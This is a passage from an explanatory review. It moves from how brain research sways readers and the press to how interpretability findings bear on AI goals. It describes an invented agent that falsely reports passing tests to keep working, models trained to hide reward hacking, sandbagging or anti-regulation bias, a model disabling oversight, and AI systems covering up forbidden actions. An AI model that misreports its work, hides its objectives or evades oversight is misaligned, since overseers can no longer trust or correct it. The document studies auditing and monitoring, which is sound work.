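*Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* tested whether neuroscience changes beliefs about people with an addiction. In an online experiment, 2,378 Germans saw a text describing addiction as a brain disease, an image of its effects on the brain, both or neither. They then answered questions about people addicted to either alcohol or cocaine. The questions covered responsibility, such as whether these people are at fault for their bad behaviour, and volition, such as whether they have complete control over their decisions.

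The text was relevant to this judgment. It stated that addiction makes people lose their ability to resist a craving, so a reader who believed it had good reason to attribute less control to them. Yet neither the text nor the image had a significant effect on its own. Together, they slightly reduced the volition that readers attributed to people addicted to cocaine (*p* = 0.048), but not to people addicted to alcohol. This was the only significant result among 12 comparisons with the group that saw neither, so it could easily be due to chance.

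The response depended on how much people said they knew about neuroscience. Among those asked about cocaine, the text and image together had no reliable effect on people who rated their knowledge at 0 out of 10. For someone who chose 5, the fitted model implies that the text and image lowered attributed volition by about half a standard deviation. This is the opposite of the pattern we would expect if knowledge of neuroscience generally made people harder to influence.

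Participants rated their own knowledge, however, and few can have been neuroscientists. People who take an interest in brain research may trust it more, or the text may have reminded them of arguments they already knew. Since the neuroscience was relevant, they weren't necessarily wrong to change their answers.

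## How do news reports present brain research?

Journalists have mostly reported brain research without questioning it, and have often used it to support things people already believed. In a sample of articles about fMRI from 1994 to 2004, 79% were uncritical in tone. Later studies of press coverage found more variety. These studies describe what journalists wrote, which is only indirect evidence of what readers concluded.

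### Three patterns in the press

Eric Racine, Ofek Bar-Ilan and Judy Illes named three patterns in press coverage of fMRI in *fMRI in the public eye* (2005). Ramani (2009), in *The brain seduction*, explains them for science journalists. They are easiest to see in examples from the press:

| Pattern | Meaning | Press example |
|---|---|---|
| Neurorealism | Treating a psychological phenomenon as real because a brain study shows activity linked to it | Reports that brain scans had confirmed the pain relief people feel from acupuncture |
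| Neuroessentialism | Treating the brain as the essence of a person, so that brain facts stand in for facts about the self | The Guardian headline "The brain can't lie" (2003) |
| Neuropolicy | Using brain research to promote a political or policy aim | A New York Times article (1998) warning that non-experts were basing child-rearing policy on preliminary findings |

People use their brains to lie, and a scan reveals a lie only if researchers interpret the brain activity correctly. The Guardian headline wrongly presents the brain as a more honest version of the person.

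Ramani's example of neuropolicy is a November 2007 New York Times column about researchers who scanned the brains of 20 undecided voters while showing them presidential candidates. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack said it was closer to astrology than to real science. The column is a good example of overinterpretation, but I doubt it counts as neuropolicy, because studying voters is different from using a scan to argue for a policy. *Neuroscience in the Public Sphere* (O'Connor, Rees and Joffe, 2012) quotes a clearer case from The Times, in which the psychiatrist Daniel Amen, who owned a chain of brain-scanning clinics, suggested scanning all presidential candidates to avoid electing another Hitler.

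### Why a scan doesn't prove that a feeling is real

The faulty inference in neurorealism has three steps:

1. People already say that acupuncture eases their pain.
2. Researchers scan people during the treatment and see a change in brain activity.
3. A news report concludes that science has now proved the pain relief to be real.

"Real" could mean two things here. If it means that people truly feel relief, the scan adds little to what they already said. Researchers usually interpret a pattern of brain activity by comparing it with people's reports of their feelings, so the pattern is not an independent check on those reports.

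If "real" means that the needles cause the relief, and not the patient's expectations, the scan doesn't show that either, because relief from expectation also involves the brain. To separate the two causes, researchers need to compare acupuncture with a convincing sham treatment, which doesn't require a scanner.

A scan could help in a narrower case, where someone suspects a patient of faking pain. If earlier studies had shown that a certain pattern of brain activity reliably separates real pain from pretended pain, finding that pattern would be evidence that the patient was sincere, though finding just any activity would not.

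Journalists can also use the same reasoning to make something seem less real. In 2010 the Daily Mail wrote that near-death experiences may "simply" be the result of an electrical storm in the dying brain. Such a storm might explain how the experience arises, but it wouldn't show whether the experience is an illusion, because seeing a real tree also depends on brain activity. O'Connor and colleagues point out that stories like this reassure people who have had such experiences that they were not deluded. The same brain finding can therefore make an experience seem more genuine and make what it appeared to reveal seem less real.

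### How often were reports uncritical?

Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes (2006), in *Brain Imaging: A Decade of Coverage in the Print Media*, counted how often articles about fMRI raised any doubts. They searched a news database for English-language articles published from 1991 to mid-2004. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they had 79 articles from general newspapers and magazines and 53 from specialised medical and science publications, 132 in total.

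They classed 104 articles (79%) as uncritical and 28 (21%) as balanced or critical. "Uncritical" covered everything from optimistic to neutral reporting, so an accurate report of a sound study would count if it mentioned no concerns. The 79% is therefore not an estimate of how many articles misled readers.

More worryingly, they found that two-thirds of the articles did not explain how fMRI works. Someone who read only those articles would not learn how indirect the evidence from a scan is.

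Only 9% of articles in the specialised publications raised a scientific or ethical concern, compared with 32% in the general press. Racine and colleagues suggest that specialised magazines may exist partly to showcase technology. Articles that covered only health research also raised concerns less often (9%) than those that covered only other research, such as studies of decision making or emotion (24%). The health benefit that articles mentioned most often was better treatment, although fMRI was more likely to help with diagnosis and monitoring.

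A search for technical terms such as "fMRI" misses articles that say only "brain scans". *Contemporary neuroscience in the media* (Racine, Waldman and colleagues, 2010) examined print coverage of neuroscience more broadly, but O'Connor and colleagues say it still covered only articles about particular technologies.

Later studies complicate the picture of an uncritical press:

- Van Atteveldt, van Aalderen-Smeets and colleagues (2014), in *Media Reporting of Neuroscience Depends on Timing, Topic and Newspaper Type*, found that newspapers were more optimistic about neuroscience during waves of heavy coverage, but no less accurate. Articles about law were often sceptical or balanced, while those about child development were often optimistic.
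- In Dutch coverage of brain imaging, *Responsible Reporting* (2015) found sensational topics and wording more often in articles that discussed limitations or disputed the research. An article can therefore be critical and sensational at once.
- Racine, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Media portrayal of a landmark neuroscience experiment on free will*, examined coverage of Benjamin Libet's 1983 study, in which brain activity began before people were aware of deciding to move. Many articles reported that the study undermined free will, even though they acknowledged problems with its method.

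The Libet coverage shows a weakness in counting caveats, because an article can mention a study's limitations and still draw a conclusion that those limitations rule out.

*Media Representation of the Ethical Issues Pertaining to Brain–Computer Interface (BCI) Technology* (2024) found much more critical coverage than Racine's team did. Of 182 articles about devices that connect the brain to a computer, about 51% were balanced or neutral, 41% negative and 8% positive. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, because this analysis groups neutral articles with balanced ones, whereas Racine's team counted them as uncritical. Even so, the share of negative articles alone is nearly twice the share that Racine's team classed as balanced or critical. The difference may reflect the subject more than any change in journalism, since a device that could be implanted in people raises worries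 about safety and privacy that a brain scan of chocolate lovers doesn't.

### What did newspapers use brain research for?

O'Connor and colleagues avoided the narrow search terms by looking for "brain" or words beginning with "neurosci", together with "research". They collected 2,931 articles from six British daily newspapers, three broadsheets and three tabloids, published from 2000 to 2010. The yearly number almost doubled between 2000 and 2006. These were the most common subjects, and one article could cover several:

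| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Improving or protecting the brain | 43% |
| Mental disorders, addiction and dementia | 36% |
| Basic functions, such as memory and sleep | 24% |
| Applied settings, such as schools, business and law | 14% |
| Parenthood | 14% |
| Individual differences, such as mood and intelligence | 12% |
| Sexuality, including differences between men and women | 11% |
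| Morality, including antisocial behaviour | 11% |

Newspapers most often used brain research to give advice. They told readers to eat certain foods, do puzzles and avoid threats such as mobile phones, and rarely mentioned that the evidence was mixed. In 2005 the Daily Mail claimed that regular crosswords and sudoku could make a brain appear up to 14 years younger. This theme fits none of the three patterns from 2005 very well, and the earlier studies of imaging technologies did not find it.

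Newspapers also used brain research to separate groups of people. Phrases such as "the teenage brain" or "the criminal brain" imply that everyone in a group has the same kind of brain, and that it differs from other people's. O'Connor and colleagues connect this to neuroessentialism. Two groups that differ on average usually still overlap a lot, which such phrases hide.

Their last theme, the brain as biological proof, is close to neurorealism. Some articles extended a finding far beyond what researchers had tested. The Daily Telegraph, for example, used research on how religious belief reduces pain to explain how martyrs endure torture.

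The team counted the subjects the articles covered, but not how often each theme appeared. The sample was also too large for them to compare every article with the research behind it. Their analysis therefore shows that these uses of brain research were prominent, but not what share of the articles got the science wrong.

### How a brain study became a story about multitasking

One finding can be followed from the journal to the reader. On 2 December 2013, the journal *PNAS* published online a study by Ingalhalikar and colleagues of brain connections in 949 people aged 8 to 22. On average, males had relatively more connections within each half of the brain, and females had more between the halves. The pattern was reversed in the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

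The study contained no data on behaviour. The researchers still suggested that the differences might explain why men and women differ in skills such as memory and spatial navigation. Their team had found such differences in skills in earlier research, but they did not test whether people's brain connections were related to their performance.

O'Connor and Joffe (2014), in *Gender on the Brain*, analysed the journal article, the university's press release, 87 news articles, 162 blog posts and 420 reader comments. They drew the comments at random from the 4,062 that readers had left under 32 of the news articles. Several popular topics entered the story only after the study was finished:

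| Topic | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Memory, social skills and navigation | The journal article, citing earlier research |
| Women's talent for multitasking | The press release |
| Skills linked with being a good mother | A researcher's remark to the press |
| Emotional women and rational men | News articles, blogs and comments |
| Who notices the dust at home | News articles, blogs and comments |

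Several headlines mentioned multitasking, although the journal article never did. One news article said that women had known for generations that they were good at it, and that the proof had finally arrived. The reasoning resembles the acupuncture example, but it has an extra flaw. People who have acupuncture at least report feeling relief, whereas this news article used a brain difference to prove a difference in behaviour that the study had never measured.

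In 2001 the Daily Telegraph had drawn a very different lesson from multitasking research. It used a study showing that people are inefficient when they do several tasks at once to argue against women "having it all". Both stories used science to support a traditional view of women's roles, though they relied on different research.

The press release encouraged this reading by saying in its first sentence that the findings supported common beliefs about how men and women behave. Two of the researchers also told journalists that the results matched stereotypes. More than a third of the news articles and nearly half of the blog posts presented the study as support for stereotypes.

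One commenter listed the telephone, the computer and the jet engine as male inventions and told women to concentrate on their handbags. Overall, 9% of comments clearly favoured men and 4% favoured women. News articles rarely favoured either sex, but those that did more often favoured women.

Not all the commenters were credulous, though. A quarter of the news articles attributed sex differences to biology, compared with 14% that mentioned upbringing and culture. Commenters mentioned the two about equally often. Some pointed out that the brain differences were small before the age of 13 and larger in older teenagers, and argued that experience might have caused them. The study couldn't settle this, but it was a reasonable objection to the idea that the sexes are "hard-wired" to differ.

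To support the claim about multitasking, researchers would have needed to test multitasking in the same people and show that those with more connections between the halves of the brain did better. Even then, they would have had to work out whether the connections improved the skill or practising the skill changed the connections.

### Does the laboratory effect explain what newspapers print?

O'Connor and colleagues see press coverage as a real-world counterpart to the 2008 text study, because a passing reference to the brain can make a weak argument look scientific. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test why journalists choose a story or how they word it. The seductive allure effect could explain this coverage only if it influences journalists, or if they have learned that readers like brain stories. An experiment with journalists could test the first possibility, and data on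 which headlines attract readers could test the second.

In the experiments, researchers added irrelevant neuroscience to a psychological explanation, whereas in the story about brain connections, the press release and journalists added unsupported psychology to a neuroscience finding.

Several simpler causes could produce the same coverage. Journalists often rely solely on the press release. Researchers can also start the exaggeration. *Smart Drugs "As Common As Coffee"* describes earlier work on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in which the media often accurately reported claims that scientists had overstated. Newspapers also prefer striking subjects. *Mapping The Coverage Of Neuroimaging Research* tracked newspaper coverage of fMRI papers from *Science* and *Nature* and found that the more sensational papers received more coverage, along with more criticism from other scientists.

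The experiments also only weakly support claims about the harm such coverage does. O'Connor and Joffe suggest that the persuasiveness of brain language and images may strengthen stereotypes, but brain images barely persuade readers, and brain language seems to please them more than it convinces them.

Reader comments come closer to showing what readers think, but few readers write them, and those who do may have unusually strong opinions. Commenters may also believe a study because its findings suit them. Interviews avoid some of these problems. O'Connor and Joffe compared the British press with interviews of 48 London residents about improving the brain. In The Psychologist, their research group reports that people often mentioned "brain-training" when asked what they associated with brain research. They could as easily have got the idea from advertisements for brain-training games as from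 newspapers.

### Is neurorealism a useful concept?

Gruber (2017), in *Three Forms of Neurorealism*, argues that neurorealism takes commonsense, judicial and rational forms, each of which serves a different kind of argument and belongs to a different kind of news story. If he is right, a simple count of neurorealist statements combines statements that serve different purposes. A light article about heartbreak and a serious one about criminal responsibility might both present a scan as proof that something is real, but only the second would use it to support a conclusion with legal consequences.

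This objection refines the concept rather than rejecting it, since Gruber also finds these statements strikingly uncritical. He suggests that one reason editors and readers don't challenge them is their link to kinds of news story.

Jokes are also hard to code. One article in the brain connections case described men as wired to hunt woolly mammoths and women as wired to notice dust. Coders can record that the article linked brain research to housework, but they can't tell how seriously the writer meant the comparison or how readers took it.

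Racine and his co-authors used "neurorealism" for a pattern in news reports, while Popescu and colleagues use it for a bias in readers who see brain images. Popescu's team argue that the bias is weak and depends on context. The bias could be weak even if newspapers constantly claimed that scans had proved feelings to be real, because readers might not believe the claims.

Some popular articles question what brain scans seem to show. *Resisting the Revelatory Scanner* (2012) describes such criticism of fMRI and warns against assuming that brain images lead people to see themselves in purely biological terms. It also warns against overstating the importance of this criticism, which may not be new or reach many people.

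## When does a finding from inside an AI system bear on its goals?

A finding from inside an AI system bears on its goals when it changes what we should expect the system to do, especially in situations where nobody has observed it. If the finding only shows where a known behaviour arises, or gives that behaviour a new name, it adds as little as the brain sentences did in the 2008 text study. Interpretability researchers have produced both kinds of finding, and readers often can't tell from a short description which kind a result is.

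### Probes, features and interventions

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read these numbers exactly and change any of them, which no brain scanner allows. But complete access to the numbers doesn't tell us how the system arrives at its answers, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

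A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the activations. To build one that detects whether a film review is positive, researchers run several hundred labelled reviews through the model and record the activations *x* at one layer. They then fit a weight *w* for each number, so that this score is above zero for positive reviews and below zero for negative ones:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

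Finally, they test the probe on reviews they didn't use to fit it. If it sorts these correctly, the activations contain information about a review's tone.

Brain researchers do almost the same thing in multi-voxel pattern analysis. They train a classifier on activity across many voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) to tell whether a person is looking at, say, a face or a house. Both methods show that the information is present, but not that the system uses it. For example, a model counting the words in a review may still carry information about the review's tone.

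Probes find only the concepts that researchers look for, but a sparse autoencoder can find others. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. The main experiments in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) allowed 32 patterns per token. Each pattern is called a "feature" and has no label at first. To label it, researchers collect passages in which the feature is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common.

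A "deception feature" is a pattern that is active in passages someone summarized as about deception. These might include spy novels and warnings about fraud as well as actual lies. The name can suggest a hidden cause that nobody has demonstrated, as with the made-up syndrome in the experiments by Giffin and colleagues.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations and observe what the model does. For example, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, obtained a pattern for capital letters by recording activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracting those for a control prompt. Researchers can then add the pattern to the activations while the model is doing something else:

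new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

Researchers can add or remove a pattern inside an AI system. If the system's behaviour changes much more than it does when they add or remove an arbitrary pattern of the same size, the pattern influences the behaviour.

Interventions have limits too. Adding a strong pattern shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does in normal use. Removing a pattern may have no effect because other parts of the network compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives in the field, treats this compensation, called the "hydra effect", as one reason researchers can find several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

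| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a concept | The information is present | Whether the system uses it |
| A labelled feature is active | The current text resembles others in which the feature was active | Whether the label is right, and whether the feature affects behaviour |
| Changing a pattern changes behaviour | The pattern can influence the behaviour | Whether it does so in normal use, and what else it influences |

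### A test of relevance

The sentence about the brain in the curse of knowledge item doesn't help a reader predict who will make the mistake, or when. We can test a finding from inside an AI system the same way. First we write down what we expect the system to do, based on the behaviour already observed. Then we add the finding and check whether any of those expectations should change.

If a system has a goal, we expect above all that it will bring about a certain outcome in varied situations and try another route when the usual one is blocked. A finding is relevant if it helps us predict what the system will do in new circumstances, such as when its instructions change or when a different action would produce the same outcome.

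Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has "behavioural faithfulness" if it produces the same outputs as the model, and "explanatory faithfulness" if its steps also match the steps inside the model. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's wrong answer to a sum. It may never have computed the right answer, or it may have computed it and agreed anyway. Both accounts fit the reply, but better arithmetic should solve the problem only if the first is true. If the second is true, we should expect the chatbot to agree with mistakes on other subjects it handles well. Evidence that the right answer was present in the activations, and that the model could use it, would favour the second account.

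That evidence would bear on the chatbot's goals but wouldn't settle what they are. The chatbot might agree in order to please the user, or it might have learned a narrow habit of repeating any number the user gives. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see what it does when repeating the number wouldn't please the user.

### One deception feature, two findings

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent writes software, runs tests on it and reports that they passed, although the log shows that they failed. Researchers examine the agent's activations and announce that "a deception feature was active" while it wrote the report.

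So far, the finding only restates what we know. The report was false, and a feature that tends to be active in text about falsehood was active. This doesn't show why the agent wrote the report or whether it will do so again. The word "deception" might even mislead us, because it implies an intention, and the agent could have misread the log.

Now suppose the researchers give the agent 200 tasks in which the tests fail:

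| Condition | False reports in 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| No change to the activations | 60 |
| Deception feature suppressed | 12 |
| An arbitrary feature suppressed | 58 |

In a further check, the agent could still read the log correctly in every condition. Misreading the log is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the false reports, and suppressing the feature should prevent many of them in similar tasks.

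Even so, the result doesn't show that the agent wanted to deceive anyone. The feature might help produce any confident claim of success, true or false. The researchers could test this by counting how often suppressing the feature also removes true reports of success. They could then vary the consequences of a failed test. If the agent gives false reports mainly when failure would end its work, and finds other ways to keep working when it can't alter the report, attributing a goal to the agent becomes reasonable.

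Learning that "a deception feature was active" can also be informative without an intervention, if nobody yet knows whether the report is false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 reports are false, and that the feature is active in 90% of the false reports and 10% of the true ones. It will then be active in 18 false reports and 98 true ones, so the chance that a report is false rises from 2% to 18/116, or about 16%, when the feature is active. That is high enough to justify checking the log, although most of the flagged reports will be true.

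Brain researchers call this problem reverse inference. They may see activity in a brain area and infer a particular mental process, although the same area is involved in many others. The strength of the inference depends on how closely the activity is linked to that process, which labeling the activity doesn't show.

### Audits of models with known hidden behaviours

To test whether internal evidence leads to correct judgments about a system, researchers need cases where they know the answer. They can train a model to behave in a certain way, then ask investigators who don't know about the training to work out what it was trained to do.

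In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave human teams a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system is scored). Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Such an exercise is hard to repeat because auditors can't take part again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built a much larger set of models to test it on.

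Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as expressing scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI or steering conversations towards an emotional bond with the user. For each behaviour, they used two training methods (examples of the behaviour or documents describing it) and combined each with two ways of training the model not to reveal the behaviour when asked. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

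The investigator could always talk to the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The team repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
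| Conversation and replies that start with words chosen by a second AI | 51.6% |
| Conversation and simulated messages from the model's users | 53.2% |
| Conversation and completions of raw text | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools needed no access to the model's activations. They got the model to produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, and used a second AI to supply many varied prompts. Among models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against disclosure, the five internal tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. Among models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than conversation alone.

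The model that was sceptical about AI laws provides the best example of an internal finding that informed a judgment. In one version of this model, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. When the model was asked generic questions, the autoencoder showed activity related to AI governance and criticism of government. The investigator therefore had reason to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

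This finding passes the relevance test because it changed what the investigator expected the model to do, and the model then did it. The features suggested that the model was biased, and conversation with the model confirmed it. The features alone didn't establish the bias, since a feature for regulation could also be active in a fair discussion of the subject.

A difference as large as that between 1 out of 16 and 8 out of 16 is unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison (*p* is about 0.02). But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case from many to show when a tool can help, and sparse autoencoders were of little benefit overall. The team had also used this model, one of 12, to develop the tools, so the autoencoder would probably look less useful on an unfamiliar model.

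The investigator sometimes had the right internal evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Steering towards honesty created a different problem, because it often made models produce false admissions of misaligned behaviour, which the investigator then followed as leads. An intervention can therefore produce the evidence that someone is looking for. A reader who saw only one of these admissions might think the steering had uncovered misaligned behaviour that had been hidden.

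Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation, are hardly goals. Internal evidence can still be necessary, despite the success of the conversational tools. The team cites another audit, *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

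The results count against treating evidence as better just because it comes from inside a system. Participants in Sandoboe and Berent's experiments preferred a brain test to an equally informative test of behaviour, and people could easily make the same mistake about AI systems.

### Plausible findings in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" voxels in its brain. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

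*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the problem in BERT, an early language model, after replacing everything the model had learned with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network. Several patterns of activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict the tone with some success.

A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. But a probe can also succeed because even a random network passes on information about its input. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" go in as different numbers and come out still different, so a probe can learn to use that difference even though the network has learned nothing about films or opinions.

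The remedy is to repeat the analysis on random copies of the network. Suppose a probe for false statements is right 85% of the time in a trained model and about 78% of the time in its random copies. Most of its success would then come from the wording of the statements, and only about seven percentage points would need an explanation based on what the model had learned. With *B* random copies, researchers can calculate:

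*p* = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 copies does as well as the trained model, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Heap and colleagues made this comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and several kinds of random copy. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model label them. A good label should make it easy to tell which words a feature is active on, so they then gave a language model each label with passages in which some words were marked, and asked it whether those were the right words.

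In many settings, labels for features from random networks did about as well as labels for features from trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed as models grew. Labels did little better than chance only in a control condition that fed the model different random numbers each time the same word appeared.

The features themselves did differ. In random networks, each feature tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. A random network could therefore have a feature that responds to the word "lie", gets the label "deception" and scores well, although the network can't produce a sensible sentence.

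A convincing label is poor evidence that a feature comes from what the model has learned, although Heap and colleagues say that some features in trained models clearly do. To show that a feature represents deception, researchers could check that it is active in lies that contain no words associated with lying, and that changing it affects whether the model lies.

Interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which causal methods produced explanations of random networks, and argues that this happens partly because networks are so large that many different accounts fit the same observations. A successful intervention is still stronger evidence than a label, particularly if researchers predicted its effect in advance and the prediction also holds on new tasks.

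### Can a system report its own goals?

Researchers can't rely on asking a language model about its goals. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about thoughts and intentions, so it can produce a convincing report of its internal states whether or not the report is true.

Lindsey's introspection study tested this by putting a known state inside the model. Lindsey told the model that someone might have inserted a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept in some trials and nothing in others. When the pattern was for capital letters, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported something related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

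Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate, depends causally on that state and is not inferred from the model's earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just from a tendency to say a particular word. The experiments give only indirect evidence that this last requirement is met.

The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and only when Lindsey added it at the right layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". The models also added details about their supposed experience that nobody could verify. Because the setting was artificial, it is unclear how far the results apply to normal use. The study doesn't address whether the models have subjective experience.

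Another of the experiments is closer to the question of goals. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the activations from before that point, the model said it had meant to write the word. Its statement about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but its claim to have intended the word was still wrong, because Lindsey had supplied the word in both cases.

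The study gives some reason to think that a model's reports about itself aren't always invented. It doesn't show that a model can report what it is trying to achieve over a long task. Noticing one strong, artificial pattern is much simpler, and the models usually failed to do even that.

### Does the wording assume the answer?

Phrases such as "deception feature" describe a network's activity in words we normally use for people. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn against using such language without justification in research on "scheming", where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend.

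They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who were close to the animals relied on such anecdotes and didn't check how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that the chimpanzee Nim could use language, then recorded and counted Nim's signs. He found that trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange.

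Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on scheming, including too few control conditions and no clear account of what would count as evidence. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model then learned that its developers had a different goal, and it sometimes disabled a means of oversight. The word "scheming" suggests that the model had a goal of its own, but following the instruction could produce the same behaviour. A control condition without the instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

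Their criticism doesn't imply that AI systems lack goals. They write that they take the risks of scheming seriously and want better methods for that reason. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue that training a system on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, doesn't rule out complex cognition in that system. Calling a system "just arithmetic" can therefore assume an answer as much as calling it deceptive can.

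How researchers describe a finding should depend on how much they have tested. In the invented case of the false reports, "a feature that is active in text about falsehood" is a fair description at first. If later tests showed that the agent gives false reports only when the truth would end its work, and finds other ways to continue when it can't alter the report, researchers could reasonably say that it misreports in order to keep working. That description would predict its behaviour better than a list of activations would.

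### From full explanations to practical monitoring

Questions about what a model was doing internally have become more practical since Summerfield and colleagues wrote. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" (Lindsey also uses quotation marks) when it acted.

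Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of the mechanisms inside a model, but now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Anthropic made this change partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Reading a system's outputs may therefore reveal less about what it will do next, which makes accurate internal evidence more valuable.

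The tools for obtaining this evidence are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers that discards noisy patterns and spurious words. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

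## Do technical details make people see more goals in an AI system, or fewer?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people a finding about an AI system's internals and measured how strongly they then believed it had goals. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In that study, a video presenting language models as companions made people attribute more mental capacities to them, but a video explaining how the models predict words did not make people attribute fewer.

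### Two predictions

A technical detail could make people see fewer goals in an AI system. Suppose a chatbot often asks another question when a user says goodbye. It may seem to want company. A reader who then learns that a pattern of numbers in its middle layers makes question words more likely can explain the behavior without a goal, and may stop thinking the chatbot wants company.

This argument assumes that people treat mechanisms and goals as rival explanations, but they can accept both. A chess program has a complete mechanical description, and it is still useful to say that it is trying to protect its queen. People also attribute goals to very simple things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a classic animation in which viewers saw moving triangles and circles as characters that chased, fought and escaped from one another, though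 they presumably knew they were looking at shapes.

The other possibility is that technical detail makes whatever claim it accompanies more convincing. Irrelevant sentences about the brain made circular explanations more satisfying, and a sentence about layers and activations might do the same for a claim about goals. A technical sentence would then strengthen both "the chatbot wants to keep people talking" and "the chatbot only predicts text" in readers' minds.

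| Claim that the technical detail accompanies | If detail makes the system look like machinery | If detail lends weight to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot wants to keep people talking" | People see fewer goals | People see more goals |
| "The chatbot only predicts text" | People see fewer goals | People see fewer goals |
| No claim | People see fewer goals | Little change |

We can't tell from the neuroscience experiments which prediction is right, because participants didn't rate whether anything had goals. Ratings of satisfaction and of goals could even move in opposite directions. For example, if a technical sentence makes the explanation "it only predicts text" more satisfying, people will see fewer goals in the system.

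The subject matter differs too. Readers in the 2008 text study already believed that people have thoughts and wants, and a sentence about the frontal lobe was unlikely to change that. Many readers are unsure whether a chatbot wants anything, so a technical detail could more easily sway them. But attributing a goal means accepting a claim as true, and irrelevant neuroscience affected agreement much less than satisfaction.

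### Machines, tools or companions

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or no video. (The published group sizes add up to 467.) The videos had the same narrator, similar graphics and the same section on how language models learn from data, but each also had a section of its own.

The machine video explained next-word prediction. Given "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", a model assigns a probability to every word it knows and picks one of the most likely, such as "beach" or "mountains". The tool video described uses for language models and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video presented the models as potential social partners. The researchers based the three videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing's behaviour by its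 physical causes, by what it is designed to do, and by its beliefs and intentions.

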